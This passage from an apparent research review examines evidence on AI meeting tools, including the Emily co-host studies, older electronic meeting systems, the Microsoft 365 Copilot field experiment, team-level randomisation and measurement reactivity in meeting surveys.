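The team's earlier co-host had told talkative people to let others contribute, with little effect. Emily, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, is less direct. After a meeting, it chats privately with each participant, asks whether everyone was able to contribute, and offers to pass on feedback to one person or the whole group. It sends feedback only with the participant's approval and doesn't tell recipients who gave it.

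Just before the next meeting, Emily talks to each person again. It uses a social psychology technique called the induced hypocrisy procedure, in which someone agrees with a norm and then recalls a time they broke it. The discomfort of noticing the inconsistency is supposed to change their behaviour. For example, a manager whose colleagues felt rushed might set herself the goal of inviting questions, then describe a meeting where she forgot to. Her goal stays on screen during the meeting, visible only to her. Emily also adds its own suggestion about making sure everyone can participate, in case nobody has sent feedback.

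### The two studies

The laboratory study had 28 participants in seven groups of three to five. They signed up with friends, colleagues or other people they knew well. Each group held two 25-minute meetings in one session, with a researcher present. They did the Lost at Sea exercise in one meeting and solved a murder mystery in the other, and the researchers alternated the order of the tasks.

The first meeting was always the control. Before it, participants only read a message saying that Emily would ask for feedback later. Houtti and colleagues included this message so that Emily's mere presence would not explain any improvement. After the first meeting, participants gave their feedback, took a ten-minute break, had the goal-setting conversation and held the second meeting.

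The field study took place at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. Ten of them used the same system in their own work meetings, with no researcher present. The first week was for fixing technical problems, the second was the control, and the third was when Emily held its goal-setting conversations. The teams had three to five members, but most meetings had only two attendees, typically one who oversaw the project and one who worked on it.

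Participants filled in the same questionnaires in both studies. The table gives median scores from 0 to 1, where higher is always better. An effect size of 0 means no consistent change, and one near 1 means almost everyone's score moved in the same direction.

| Measure | Laboratory, control → Emily | Effect size | Firm, control → Emily | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily influenced how I took part | 0.13 → 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.49 |
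| Discussion quality | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Efficiency | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Freedom from status effects | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Teamwork | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 0.37 (a fall) |
| Communication | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.04 |

Four of the five measures of meeting quality improved significantly in the laboratory, but none did at the firm. People at the firm also seemed less willing to give feedback. In the laboratory, 20 of the 28 participants gave feedback. At the firm, four of the ten employees did, and three of those four offered only praise.

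### How far to trust the comparison

Ten people are too few to rule out a benefit at the firm. Emily's reported influence there had an effect size of 0.49 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), whereas the laboratory's effect of 0.44 on teamwork was clearly significant. The field study could therefore have missed effects as large as some found in the laboratory.

The firm's ratings also had little room to rise, because employees had already given their meetings median scores of 0.94 to 1.00 on four of the five quality measures in the control week. The fifth, efficiency, was the only measure with the same starting median in both settings, 0.84. The medians also ended up close together, at 0.93 in the laboratory and 0.91 at the firm, though the rise at the firm could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

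The difference in willingness to give feedback is also less certain than it looks. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13 when comparing 20 of 28 laboratory participants with four of ten employees. If people in both places were equally willing, chance would produce a split at least this unlikely about 13% of the time. If 40 employees had taken part and 40% had still given feedback, the p-value would have been below 0.05.

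Group size is a more serious problem, because it changes what Emily can do. Emily hides the sender's name, but in a meeting of two the recipient knows who sent the feedback. Equal speaking time may also not be a sensible goal when one person is explaining the work to the other. The same firm might have reacted differently if the researchers had tried Emily in meetings of five.

In the laboratory, the control meeting always came first, so groups may have rated the second meeting higher because they had got used to the platform and to solving puzzles together. A few extra groups with two control meetings would have shown how much ratings rise without Emily. Practice probably mattered less at the firm, where people already met regularly and had spent a week on the platform, so it may have widened the gap between the two settings.

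There is also little firm evidence that Emily changed behaviour, even in the laboratory. The researchers compared how unequal the shares of speaking time were within each group (p = 0.11) and how far each person was from an equal share (p = 0.15). The first test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for improvement, and its p-value would be about 0.22 if it had allowed for change in either direction. Houtti and colleagues argue that seven groups were too few for a significant result, and that both analyses found a change in the same direction, which suggests a small to moderate effect. But both analyses use the same recordings, so their agreement is weak additional evidence. The paper's abstract is too confident when it states that the agent "made speaking times more balanced".

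### What the interviews add

Houtti and colleagues interviewed nine of the ten employees for about 25 minutes each. The interviews suggest why a tool that people used readily in a laboratory met resistance at work, though they can't make the numbers more precise.

One reason was that employees went from one short meeting to the next in a firm that valued billable hours, and several tried to rush through the conversation with Emily. In the laboratory, participants had time set aside for these conversations and nothing else to get to. One employee with a client meeting coming up told Emily that the goal was to "get things done". Emily suggested thinking about who got to speak, and the employee adopted that goal and felt "more mindful of it during the meeting". When Emily pressed another employee for a better answer, they realised that for months they had expected a consultant to understand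 more than was reasonable, and they decided to go back to basics in the next meeting.

Many employees also thought Emily's questions did not suit their meetings. Asking whether everyone felt included seemed excessive after a quick check-in about "what we have to do the rest of the day", as one put it. Another thought such questions would make more sense for a major client meeting. The laboratory groups had tasks to discuss for 25 minutes, so they could more easily answer questions about the quality of the discussion.

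Junior employees liked the idea of giving feedback to a manager without a confrontation, while senior employees were more worried about what people would lose by avoiding one. One senior employee said that consultants must learn to give and receive difficult feedback because clients can be difficult too. Another thought that people word their criticism more carefully when they have to deliver it themselves. Both objections depend on having junior colleagues to train, and the groups of friends who solved a murder mystery in the laboratory had none.

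Finally, many employees preferred to give feedback in person, where they could explain themselves, see the other person's reaction and hear their side. "I would like to do it myself," said one, who cared deeply about the team. Emily also duplicated an existing procedure at the firm, in which someone from human resources passed feedback between colleagues.

Employees mostly ignored Emily's role as a go-between and used Emily to think about their own conduct, which the questionnaires would also have missed. A company that counted only the feedback sent would have considered the trial a failure, although some employees found the reflection valuable.

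These explanations come from nine people at one firm and don't show which obstacle mattered most. They are more useful for predicting what a better model would change. A model that knew the purpose of each meeting could ask more suitable questions, or none after a quick check-in, but it could not give people more time or make them prefer software to a conversation. Houtti and colleagues suggest moving the reflection to a quieter part of the day. They suspect the MeetingCoach dashboard would also have failed at the firm, because employees would have had no time to study it.

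### Electronic meeting systems: better results at work

A much older technology produced the opposite pattern. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers and companies built meeting rooms in which every participant had a computer. People typed ideas at the same time, usually anonymously, and the software collected them on a shared screen and counted votes. These electronic meeting systems, also called group support systems, had some of the same aims as today's AI tools, such as helping quiet people contribute. Researchers tested them for two decades, both in the laboratory and at work.

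Robichaux (1993), in *Selection Criteria and Facilitation Training for the Study of Groupware*, summarises the early results. In laboratories, some experiments found that group support systems improved decisions and others found no difference. Satisfaction rose in some, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest. In companies, nearly every study reported better, faster and more satisfying meetings. Nunamaker, Vogel and colleagues (1989), in *Experience at IBM with group support systems*, reported that working hours fell by 56% at one IBM site. In a later study of 33 IBM sites and more than 15,000 people, researchers estimated that an hour with the system was equivalent to 2.61 hours of ordinary meeting, a saving of about 62%.

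Two reviews of group support systems found benefits more often in organisations than in the laboratory. *An Assessment of Group Support Systems Experimental Research* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 1998) covered about 200 controlled experiments. In comparisons between groups using a system and groups meeting face to face, the most common result was no difference, and only 16.6% of the comparisons favoured the system. *Case and field studies of group support systems* (2000), by the same reviewers, examined 38 studies in organisations and found improvements in 91.5% of cases.

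The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the success rate is five times as high. In a controlled experiment, a real but modest improvement counts as "no difference" if there are too few groups to detect it. The share of positive results rose to 29% in experiments that had seven to ten groups per condition and asked them to generate ideas. A case study doesn't need a minimum number of groups if it counts an improvement whenever participants report one. The 91.5% can't be a share of the 38 studies, since 35 of 38 would be 92.1%, so it is presumably a share of the separate results within them. Still, different ways of counting are unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

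### The 24 differences

Dennis, Nunamaker and Vogel (1990), in *A Comparison of Laboratory and Field Research*, argued that the laboratory and field findings did not contradict each other, because researchers had studied different situations. They identified 24 potentially important differences and sorted them into four areas: organisational context, group, task and system.

At work, employees share norms, have incentives to do well, and deal with problems related to their own experience. Experimenters mostly recruited students and put them together as equals for one session, while companies sent managers and professionals who knew the task, had worked together before and differed in rank. Tasks varied in type, complexity and clarity. The systems varied partly in who ran them. In some sessions a trained facilitator guided the discussion, in others an assistant just operated the software,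 and in others the group managed alone.

Differences in rank could make these tools more useful at work than in the laboratory. IBM found anonymity particularly beneficial because it reduced the fear of reprisals and let people of different status contribute. Experiments with small groups found that anonymous members were more critical, but several found no improvement in overall performance. This would make sense if most of the participants were students with no boss in the room, because they had less need for the protection of anonymity. Differences in rank probably made these systems more useful at work for the same reason that they made Emily attractive to junior employees. But Emily lost the advantage of anonymity in meetings of two.

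Group size is another likely cause, and it appears in an earlier version of the list, *GDSS laboratory experiments and field studies* (1989). Laboratory experiments helped show why size should matter. Robichaux describes a series in which groups of four produced more good ideas when they typed them than when they spoke. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a delay to the software to imitate waiting for a turn, so much of the benefit came from not having to wait.

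People wait longer to speak in larger groups. In an hour, five people could speak for 12 minutes each, but 20 people would have only three minutes each. Companies often used electronic meeting systems with larger groups than experimenters did, which should have made the systems look better at work. But the consulting firm's meetings were smaller than the laboratory groups, which should have made Emily look worse there. Both technologies may work best when several people compete to speak, which could partly explain why they did better in different settings.

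However, with a list of 24 differences, researchers can explain almost any gap between laboratory and workplace results after the fact. A typical experiment differs from a typical company session in many ways at once, and if each difference could only be present or absent, there would be more than 16 million combinations. Researchers have to change the differences separately to find out which ones matter.

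People may use the same software differently in the laboratory and at work. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) describes 20 years of work with one meeting system, including a series of laboratory experiments and two major field studies. Its theory is that a system's effects depend on how each group adapts it. For example, a group that thinks the software is meant to save time may vote on an item and move straight to the next, even if the designers wanted the vote to start a discussion. The consultants adapted Emily in a similar way when they used it as a private coach rather than a messenger.

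### Facilitators, weak comparisons and willing users

The field results may also have looked good for reasons unrelated to the software. A trained facilitator can improve a meeting, even without computers, by keeping people to the agenda and stopping early criticism. IBM concluded that a meeting centre needed a staff of five, including two facilitators and a third in training. Researchers who compared a facilitated software session with an ordinary meeting measured the combined effect of the software, the facilitator and the extra planning.

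An experiment can separate these effects by giving some groups the software, some a facilitator, some both and some neither. *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* used this design with 48 groups. Robichaux reports that in a study by Anson with the same four conditions, groups with neither performed worst, and groups with both were the most cohesive and had the best opinion of the process. In a follow-up, groups with the software rated the process and results more highly when they also had a facilitator. The facilitator therefore probably accounts for some of the benefit that companies saw, although the software seems to have contributed too.

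Many field studies also lacked a proper control group. *An Evaluation of Electronic Meeting Systems to Support Strategic Management* (Dennis, Tyran and colleagues, 1990) covered 17 organisations and measured success by asking people to compare the electronic approach with the manual one. Such comparisons depend on memory and impressions, which misled the freelancers in the Copilot experiment about how much time they had saved.

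Dennis, Tyran and colleagues also describe the organisations that used these systems for strategic planning as few and "self-selected". An organisation that sees no use for such a system will not book the room, so the studies leave out sessions that would have been disappointing. Groups could also choose what to use the room for. They chose strategic planning, where typing in parallel was most likely to help, while the consultants tried Emily in whatever meetings they had that week. Several of the researchers also worked at the University of Arizona, which had developed one of the leading systems, so they had a stake in its success.

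Some sessions went badly. Dennis, Tyran and colleagues attribute most of these to poor communication between the organiser and the participants, or to events outside the meeting. A laboratory study would probably miss the first cause, because the researcher gives everyone the same instructions.

In these counts, company studies reported better results than experiments. This does not show that the software worked better in companies, because the company studies usually involved more help, more willing users and weaker comparisons.

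### How often laboratory and field results agree

Emily and the electronic meeting systems are only two cases, and they support opposite conclusions. In a much larger comparison, *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999) examined 38 pairs of average effects from laboratory and field studies and concluded that psychology laboratories had generally found truths instead of trivialities. Other researchers then cited this conclusion to argue that their new findings would generalise.

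Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with the 217 comparisons mentioned earlier, drawn from 82 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). Laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.71 overall, close to the earlier 0.73, but the correlation depended heavily on the subject area.

| Effects compared | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that reversed direction |
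|---|---|---|
| Organisational psychology | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Small laboratory effects, all subjects | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects, all subjects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects, all subjects | 0.83 | 3% |

Social psychologists studied more small effects than organisational psychologists did, which explains part of the difference between the two disciplines. If a tool improves meetings only slightly in a laboratory, a company should therefore be less confident that it will help at all. Within organisational psychology, laboratory studies of performance evaluation and leadership predicted field results less well than studies of other topics.

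Effects can differ in size between the laboratory and the field even when the correlation is high. If every effect were half as large in the field, the correlation would still be 1, because the effects would keep the same relative sizes. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was about 0.17 in both settings. But *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, which compared 203 pairs of work-related effects, found an average of 0.25 in the laboratory and only 0.14 in the field. Mitchell's fitted line for organisational psychology predicts a field effect of about 0.22 from a laboratory effect of 0.25, so the two analyses disagree about how much an effect typically shrinks at work.

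Mitchell's figures are not enough to conclude from the size of Emily's effect on discussion quality (0.69) that its direction is almost certain to hold at work. Each of his pairs compares averages from whole bodies of research, in which the quirks of individual studies partly cancel out. Emily's result comes from one study of 28 people, so it could differ from the next laboratory result as well as from the result in a company.

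Most research on work is not about meetings, although Mitchell included some comparisons between real groups and groups formed for an experiment. *That Laboratory-Derived Findings Generalize to Work Teams* searched for evidence on teams in particular and found that researchers had repeatedly pointed out the lack of such evidence but had done little to produce any.

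## Randomised field experiments in ordinary work

Much of the favourable evidence on electronic meeting systems came from organisations that had chosen to use them. Field experiments avoid this self-selection because researchers assign a tool at random among people doing their ordinary jobs. The people who don't get the tool show what would have happened without it.

Microsoft researchers led the two large field experiments that bear directly on meetings. In one, office workers received an AI assistant, and software logs recorded how they spent their time but not how well their meetings went. In the other, employees answered short questions about their goals before meetings and rated the quality of the meetings afterwards, but asking for these ratings seems to have changed how they behaved.

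### Six months with Copilot at 66 firms

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Dillon and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen by lottery, received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, which made a lottery easy to justify. A firm that set aside 50 licences recruited at least 100 suitable workers and assigned the licences among them at random. Most firms kept to these assignments for about six months. Copilot could summarise meetings, answer questions about them and draft emails, but using it was optional.

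The researchers measured the results with telemetry, automatic records that showed them when people opened emails, joined video calls and edited documents, but not what anyone wrote or said. They had at least four months of records from before the lottery, so they could compare each worker's change with that of colleagues at the same firm.

| Measure | Average before | Change for people offered Copilot | Significant? | Change for regular users |
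|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | Yes | −3.56 hours |
| Teams meeting time per week | 5.22 hours | +0.081 hours | No | +0.19 hours |
| Recurring meeting time per week | 2.32 hours | +0.025 hours | No | +0.058 hours |
| Meetings joined late or left early | 31% | +0.5 points | Yes | +1.1 points |
| Time to finish a document with several editors | 288 hours | −42 hours | Yes | −73 hours |

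"Regular users" here means people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

The workers with the most to gain probably did not take part. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms in the experiment, reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of it because taking part meant only a 50% chance of a licence. Some managers with the fullest calendars may therefore have received their licences outside the lottery.

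### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

The 1.29 hours is an intention-to-treat estimate, the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not people use it. It compares everyone who won a licence with everyone who didn't. Comparing only the keenest users with the people who didn't win one would lose the benefit of random assignment.

The figure for regular users is the effect of the offer divided by the increase in the share of regular users that the offer caused. The published estimates imply that the lottery raised this share by 1.29 / 3.56, or about 36 percentage points. If those extra regular users accounted for the whole saving, they saved an average of 3.56 hours each. The calculation uses the increase rather than the share of winners who became regular users because some losers obtained licences anyway. For example, the increase would be 36 points if 39% of winners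 and 3% of losers became regular users.

This division assumes that people who used Copilot only occasionally saved nothing. That is unlikely, because over 90% of the winners used it at least once. If about 54% of the winners were occasional users who each saved half an hour a week, they would account for 0.27 of the 1.29 hours, and the saving per regular user would fall from 3.56 hours to about 2.8.

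The 1.29 hours is the better starting point for a company that plans to buy licences for a whole department, since some of its employees will ignore the tool too. The users' figure is more relevant if the company intends to take licences away from people who don't use them. Use also varied between firms, with the average winner using Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Which firm people worked for predicted their use much better than how they had worked before.

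### Two measures of email time

The two analyses of the experiment give very different estimates of the time saved on email. The earlier one found that people offered Copilot spent 12 minutes less per week reading email, from an average of 2.8 hours. The later one found a saving of 77 minutes, from 11.65 hours.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two analyses defined email time. The earlier one added up the time people spent reading messages. The later one measured sessions, which continue until someone goes 15 minutes without opening an email. If a worker reads one message at 10:00 and another at 10:12, and works on a report in between, the whole 12 minutes count as email. Sessions also include time spent writing replies, which the earlier measure left out. The true saving in email time therefore probably lies between 12 and 77 minutes. People also seem to have checked their email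 in fewer, longer blocks, which is a benefit but not the same as an hour of free time.

Telemetry avoids the guesswork of surveys, but researchers still have to decide what counts as an hour of email, and here that decision may have changed the result sixfold.

### What the meeting result rules out

Workers used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, than in any other application. Yet those who were offered it spent 0.081 hours more per week in Teams meetings, or about five minutes. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 0.046 hours. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

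0.081 ± (1.96 × 0.046) = −0.009 to +0.171 hours

The range is from about half a minute less to ten minutes more per week. The upper end is 3% of the time people already spent in Teams meetings, so the experiment was precise enough to detect small changes. For regular users the range is wider, from about 1.5 minutes less to 24 minutes more.

The result is strong evidence that handing out individual licences in 2023 and 2024 did not free people from meetings. A company that expected each licence to save even five minutes of meetings a week would not have seen that saving. The finding is more believable because it comes from Microsoft, which sells the product. In Microsoft's scripted-meeting experiment, Copilot users saved about half an hour catching up on one missed meeting. If workers had often skipped meetings and read the summaries instead, their meeting time should have fallen.

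But the result doesn't show whether the meetings improved. In the logs, an hour of meeting looks the same whether the team makes three good decisions or none, and a participant looks the same whether they lead the discussion or answer email throughout. Dillon and colleagues counted only scheduled Teams meetings, so they missed spontaneous calls and meetings in person. They also had to leave out ten firms that mostly used other video software.

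### Two explanations for unchanged meeting time

Dillon and colleagues consider two reasons why meeting time did not fall. One is that opposite changes cancelled out. If summaries make meetings more useful, some teams may finish sooner while others start to meet for brainstorming they would once have done by email. The other is that employees have to coordinate with colleagues to change their meetings, but need hardly any coordination to change how they handle their own inbox.

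The researchers favour the second explanation. They argue that if people had started to use meetings for different work, the mix of meetings should have changed, and it barely did. The number of large meetings rose slightly, but the increase was concentrated in the first month and may have consisted of Copilot training sessions. This argument is only moderately convincing, because a team could replace half an hour of status reports with half an hour of brainstorming in the same weekly slot without changing the telemetry.

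They also point out that people with Copilot were more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which one person can decide to do. But the increase was half a percentage point, or one extra late arrival or early exit every 20 weeks for someone with ten meetings a week. If coordination were the only obstacle and people trusted the summaries, the increase would probably be larger.

People offered Copilot finished documents with several editors about 14% sooner, but there was no clear change for documents with a single editor. The tool therefore seemed to help with some shared work. Unlike people in a meeting, though, the editors of a document don't all have to be present at the same time.

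Comparing workers by the share of their colleagues who also had licences tests the coordination explanation directly. Meeting time rose by 0.029 hours among workers with an above-average share and by 0.13 hours among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because even in the above-average group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, often just one or two people.

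The earlier analysis offers some support for the idea that changes cancelled out, since it found equal numbers of firms with significant rises and significant falls in meeting time. But testing 56 firms separately would produce about three significant results by chance, split roughly evenly between rises and falls. Without knowing how many firms were in each group, it is hard to say whether Copilot's effects differed between firms.

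The unchanged meeting time may also depend less on the AI model than the email result does. A better model could write more reliable summaries, which might lead more people to skip meetings, but managers would still decide whether to cancel them.

### Why individual licences are a poor test of a group tool

Suppose one person in a weekly five-person meeting has an AI notetaker, and its summaries help the group finish five minutes early. Everyone saves the same amount of time, so if another attendee is in the control group, comparing the two will show no benefit even though the tool worked.

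Economists call it a spillover when a treatment affects people who did not receive it. Spillovers are especially likely with meetings, because everyone who stays to the end spends the same time there. In the Copilot experiment, the workers given Copilot and the control workers were at the same firms, and some firms recruited all their participants from one department. Adding more participants would not remove the bias, because the new control workers would attend the same meetings as the new Copilot users.

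Randomising individuals can also prevent a benefit that appears only when the whole team has the tool. A team might stop holding status meetings once everyone can ask an assistant what the others have done. If only one member in eight has the assistant, the meeting has to continue for the other seven. The experiment then gives a fair estimate of the effect of a single licence, but a company that plans to equip everybody needs to know the effect of giving the assistant to whole teams.

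By contrast, individual randomisation suits work that people do separately. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave 2,895 customer service agents an AI assistant for four weeks and withheld it from another 3,045. The assistant suggested replies to customers, and the company allocated customers to agents as before. Agents without the assistant would have gained little from the suggestions it made to their colleagues.

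### Randomising whole teams

The obvious remedy is to give the tool to everyone in some teams and no one in others. Colleagues could then agree on new habits, and most spillovers would stay inside the teams that had the tool. Teams that often meet each other would have to be in the same group, so researchers might need to randomise whole departments.

The price is precision. Members of a team attend many of the same meetings, so eight teammates provide much less information than eight unrelated workers. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent people as:

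n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each team, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between teams. With 400 employees in 50 teams of eight and a ρ of 0.3, the result is 400 / 3.1, or about 129. The researchers would have to recruit three times as many people to get the precision of an experiment that randomised individuals.

Randomising whole teams requires many participants. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a laboratory study of AI in creative teamwork, recruited 450 students but had only 30 teams in each of its five conditions. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions, which is a large effect. The Copilot experiment had thousands of workers and months of earlier records, so it had the same chance of detecting a change in meeting time of about 0.035 standard deviations, or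 eight minutes a week. Researchers therefore choose partly between a precise estimate of the effect of single licences and a rough estimate of the effect of equipping a whole team.

Researchers can learn more from a team experiment by varying how many members receive the tool. In an experiment with 60 teams, for example, 20 could get no licences, 20 could get licences for a randomly chosen half of their members, and 20 could get licences for everyone. Comparing the unlicensed members of the half-equipped teams with people in the teams without licences measures the spillover. Comparing licensed people in the fully equipped and half-equipped teams shows how much more the tool does when all of a person's colleagues have it. A company that plans to equip everybody eventually could run such an experiment by drawing lots for the order of the rollout.

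### Newer experiments with teams and AI

Several recent experiments randomise pairs or teams, but most differ from ordinary meetings. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The business problems were real, but the researchers assigned the partners, so the study provides little evidence about established teams.

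*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All of them had Copilot. Some pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it together, while others worked as they liked. This design can show whether instructions help people use a tool, but not whether a team is better off with the tool than without it, or whether people would still follow the procedure a month later.

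Some experiments take place only partly in the field. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. The pairs with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker. The researchers then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. The public's reactions were therefore field data, but the teamwork took place on a platform the researchers had built for the study.

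An experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm comes closer to ordinary work. Some received an AI assistant with access to the organisation's own knowledge. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections in the firm's collaboration networks and exchanged knowledge more often. This suggests that AI can increase contact between colleagues, which could keep meeting time from falling.

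The two published summaries disagree about how the researchers randomised the experiment. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* states that they randomised the 42 teams, while *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* states that they randomised the teams' members. If they randomised teams, the experiment had 42 independent units, not 316. If they randomised individuals, some people in the control group worked beside colleagues who had the assistant, and any new connection between them would have raised the figures for both groups. The summaries also differ on the cause, with one suggesting that the assistant freed up time for collaboration and the other that it made collaboration easier.

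A trial by De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, should provide a record of what people said to each other, which the Copilot experiment lacked. They planned to hire 330 freelancers to work on a paid project, some alone and some in pairs, and to give half of them AI. Each worker can consult a supervisor who knows things about the firm that the worker doesn't. The researchers log every exchange and classify its content, for example as solving a problem or asking for help. The work was due to finish on 30 November 2026. With 55 pairs in each condition, they expect to detect effects of about 0.40 standard deviations. The pairs are newly formed, so the trial will not show how AI changes a team with years of shared habits.

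### Asking about goals before meetings

The other large field experiment tested an idea behind some AI meeting tools without using AI. The prototypes in *Are We On Track?* and the Meeting Purpose Assistant were meant to make people think about a meeting's purpose. *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a much simpler prompt would improve meetings. The experiment covered 361 employees of a global technology company and 7,196 of their meetings over two weeks.

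Five minutes before a meeting, 163 of the employees received a short survey in their Teams chat. It asked what success would look like and offered a fixed list of answers, such as "Decision is made" and "Everyone feels heard". It also asked how clearly the goals had been communicated and how effective they expected the meeting to be. The other 198 employees received no survey beforehand. Two minutes after the scheduled end, both groups received a survey asking them to rate the meeting's effectiveness on a six-point scale.

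The questions raised the ratings by an estimated 0.07 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.21, p = 0.36). This is not evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of 0.15 points, the difference the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect.

Many people also answered too late for the questions to help. More than half of the completed pre-meeting surveys came in over 15 minutes after delivery, when the meeting should have been under way for at least ten minutes. The median delay was 26 minutes and a typical meeting was scheduled for 30, so many participants were stating their goals when the meeting was nearly over.

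Tankelevitch and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for meetings where people had answered within 15 minutes, using the same kind of calculation as for regular Copilot users. The result was inconclusive, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.77, about four times as wide as the original. Some of these answers would still have arrived after the meeting had started.

### Why the questions may have had little effect

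Some of the obstacles concerned timing. One participant prepared hours ahead, so a question five minutes before the start came "way past time when I would change anything". The researchers had excluded meetings with fewer than ten free minutes beforehand, which removed most meetings in a back-to-back run. They therefore tested the questions under less time pressure than many employees face, but 60% of participants still named lack of time as a barrier to considering the goals of meetings they organised.

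Others came from the way meetings work. Participants had organised only 28% of the meetings, and a typical meeting had seven invitees. Often only one of the seven had thought about the goal, and that person was not in charge. One employee had already told the organiser of his daily team meeting that it was a waste of time, but the organiser disagreed. As in the Copilot experiment, the researchers randomised individuals even though the outcome depended on groups.

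An AI tool could overcome some of these problems. It could show the organiser questions when she schedules the meeting, tailor them to the subject, or skip routine meetings. The on-screen question that Chen and colleagues tested also appears to everybody at once, and nine of their 15 participants thought it would encourage the team to reflect together. The field experiment doesn't show that such tools would fail, but their designers can't assume that questions about goals are enough to make people run better meetings.

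At the end of the study, employees who had received the pre-meeting questions rated their interest in future prompts about their goals about a third of a point lower than the others did, on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Two weeks of real use seem to have made the prompts less appealing, probably because these employees had twice as many surveys to answer. Most people in both groups were still interested, but designers should be cautious about enthusiasm measured after an hour with a prototype.

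### When the measurement changes the meeting

Both groups reported that their goals had become clearer over the two weeks and that they communicated those goals more often. The largest increase was 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, in how often organisers communicated goals. None of these increases differed significantly between the groups. In written comments, 60% of the control group and 57% of the treatment group described becoming more aware of something about their meetings or behaving differently.

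Tankelevitch and colleagues think that the survey after each meeting caused much of this. Having to rate every meeting may lead people to wonder what the meetings are for. One person in the control group noticed that she usually knew the goal of her own meetings but did not make it clear to everyone else. Another began to think about goals and agendas before and after meetings.

Researchers call this measurement reactivity, which is a change in behaviour caused by being measured or questioned. It can hide a real effect. Suppose that thinking regularly about goals raises the quality of someone's meetings by 0.3 points, and that a survey before or after the meeting is enough to start the habit. A second survey adds nothing. The improvements would be:

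| | No survey after the meeting | Survey after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| No question beforehand | 0 | +0.3 |
| Question beforehand | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Tankelevitch and colleagues' experiment had only the two groups in the right-hand column. In this example, the researchers would find no difference between those groups, even though a company that introduced the question without the survey would gain 0.3 points.

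The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm it. Every participant got the surveys after meetings, so there was no comparison group without them. The participants were volunteers in a study about meetings, and some may have reported progress because they thought it was expected. Participants may also have had clearer goals in those two weeks for reasons unrelated to the study.

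### Ways to reduce the problem

The most informative solution is to run all four groups in the table, although each group would be half as large. Psychologists use a similar arrangement, the Solomon four-group design, to find out whether a test affects the people who take it. All participants would answer one questionnaire at the end, so the researchers could compare people who had rated every meeting with people who had rated none.

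An easier option is to ask about fewer meetings. The experiment covered about 20 meetings per person, but one person's ratings tend to be similar, so the later ones add little information. The formula for teams applies here too, with ratings in place of people. If ρ is 0.3, then 20 ratings from one person are worth about 3.0 independent ratings, and four are worth about 2.1. Asking about a random fifth of the meetings would therefore keep about 70% of the information and interrupt people far less often. It would also reduce fatigue, which probably contributed to the 38% of ratings that were missing.

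Researchers can also collect data without asking participants anything, such as whether invitations state a goal, whether meetings end on time and how many people decline. These records would let them include a control group that never sees a survey. However, none of these measures shows whether a meeting was worthwhile, and people may end a meeting on time by postponing the difficult decision.

Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually judge meeting effectiveness from transcripts, but caution that such measures still need validation. In Li and Chu's test, language models' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with human ratings for meetings without assigned roles. AI ratings could also be biased towards one group in an experiment. For example, if a tool prompts people to state their goals aloud, their transcripts will contain more talk about goals, and a model may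 rate those meetings as more effective even if they achieved nothing more. Before using AI ratings in an experiment, researchers would have to check them against what the teams decided and whether they carried it out.

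## Usage records, surveys and the limits set by consent and privacy

Most organisations that adopt an AI meeting tool count how often people use it and ask staff whether it helps, but never run an experiment. These usage records and surveys come from ordinary work and can cover far more people than a trial of a prototype, though they rarely show what would have happened without the tool.

### Counting meetings and assuming minutes

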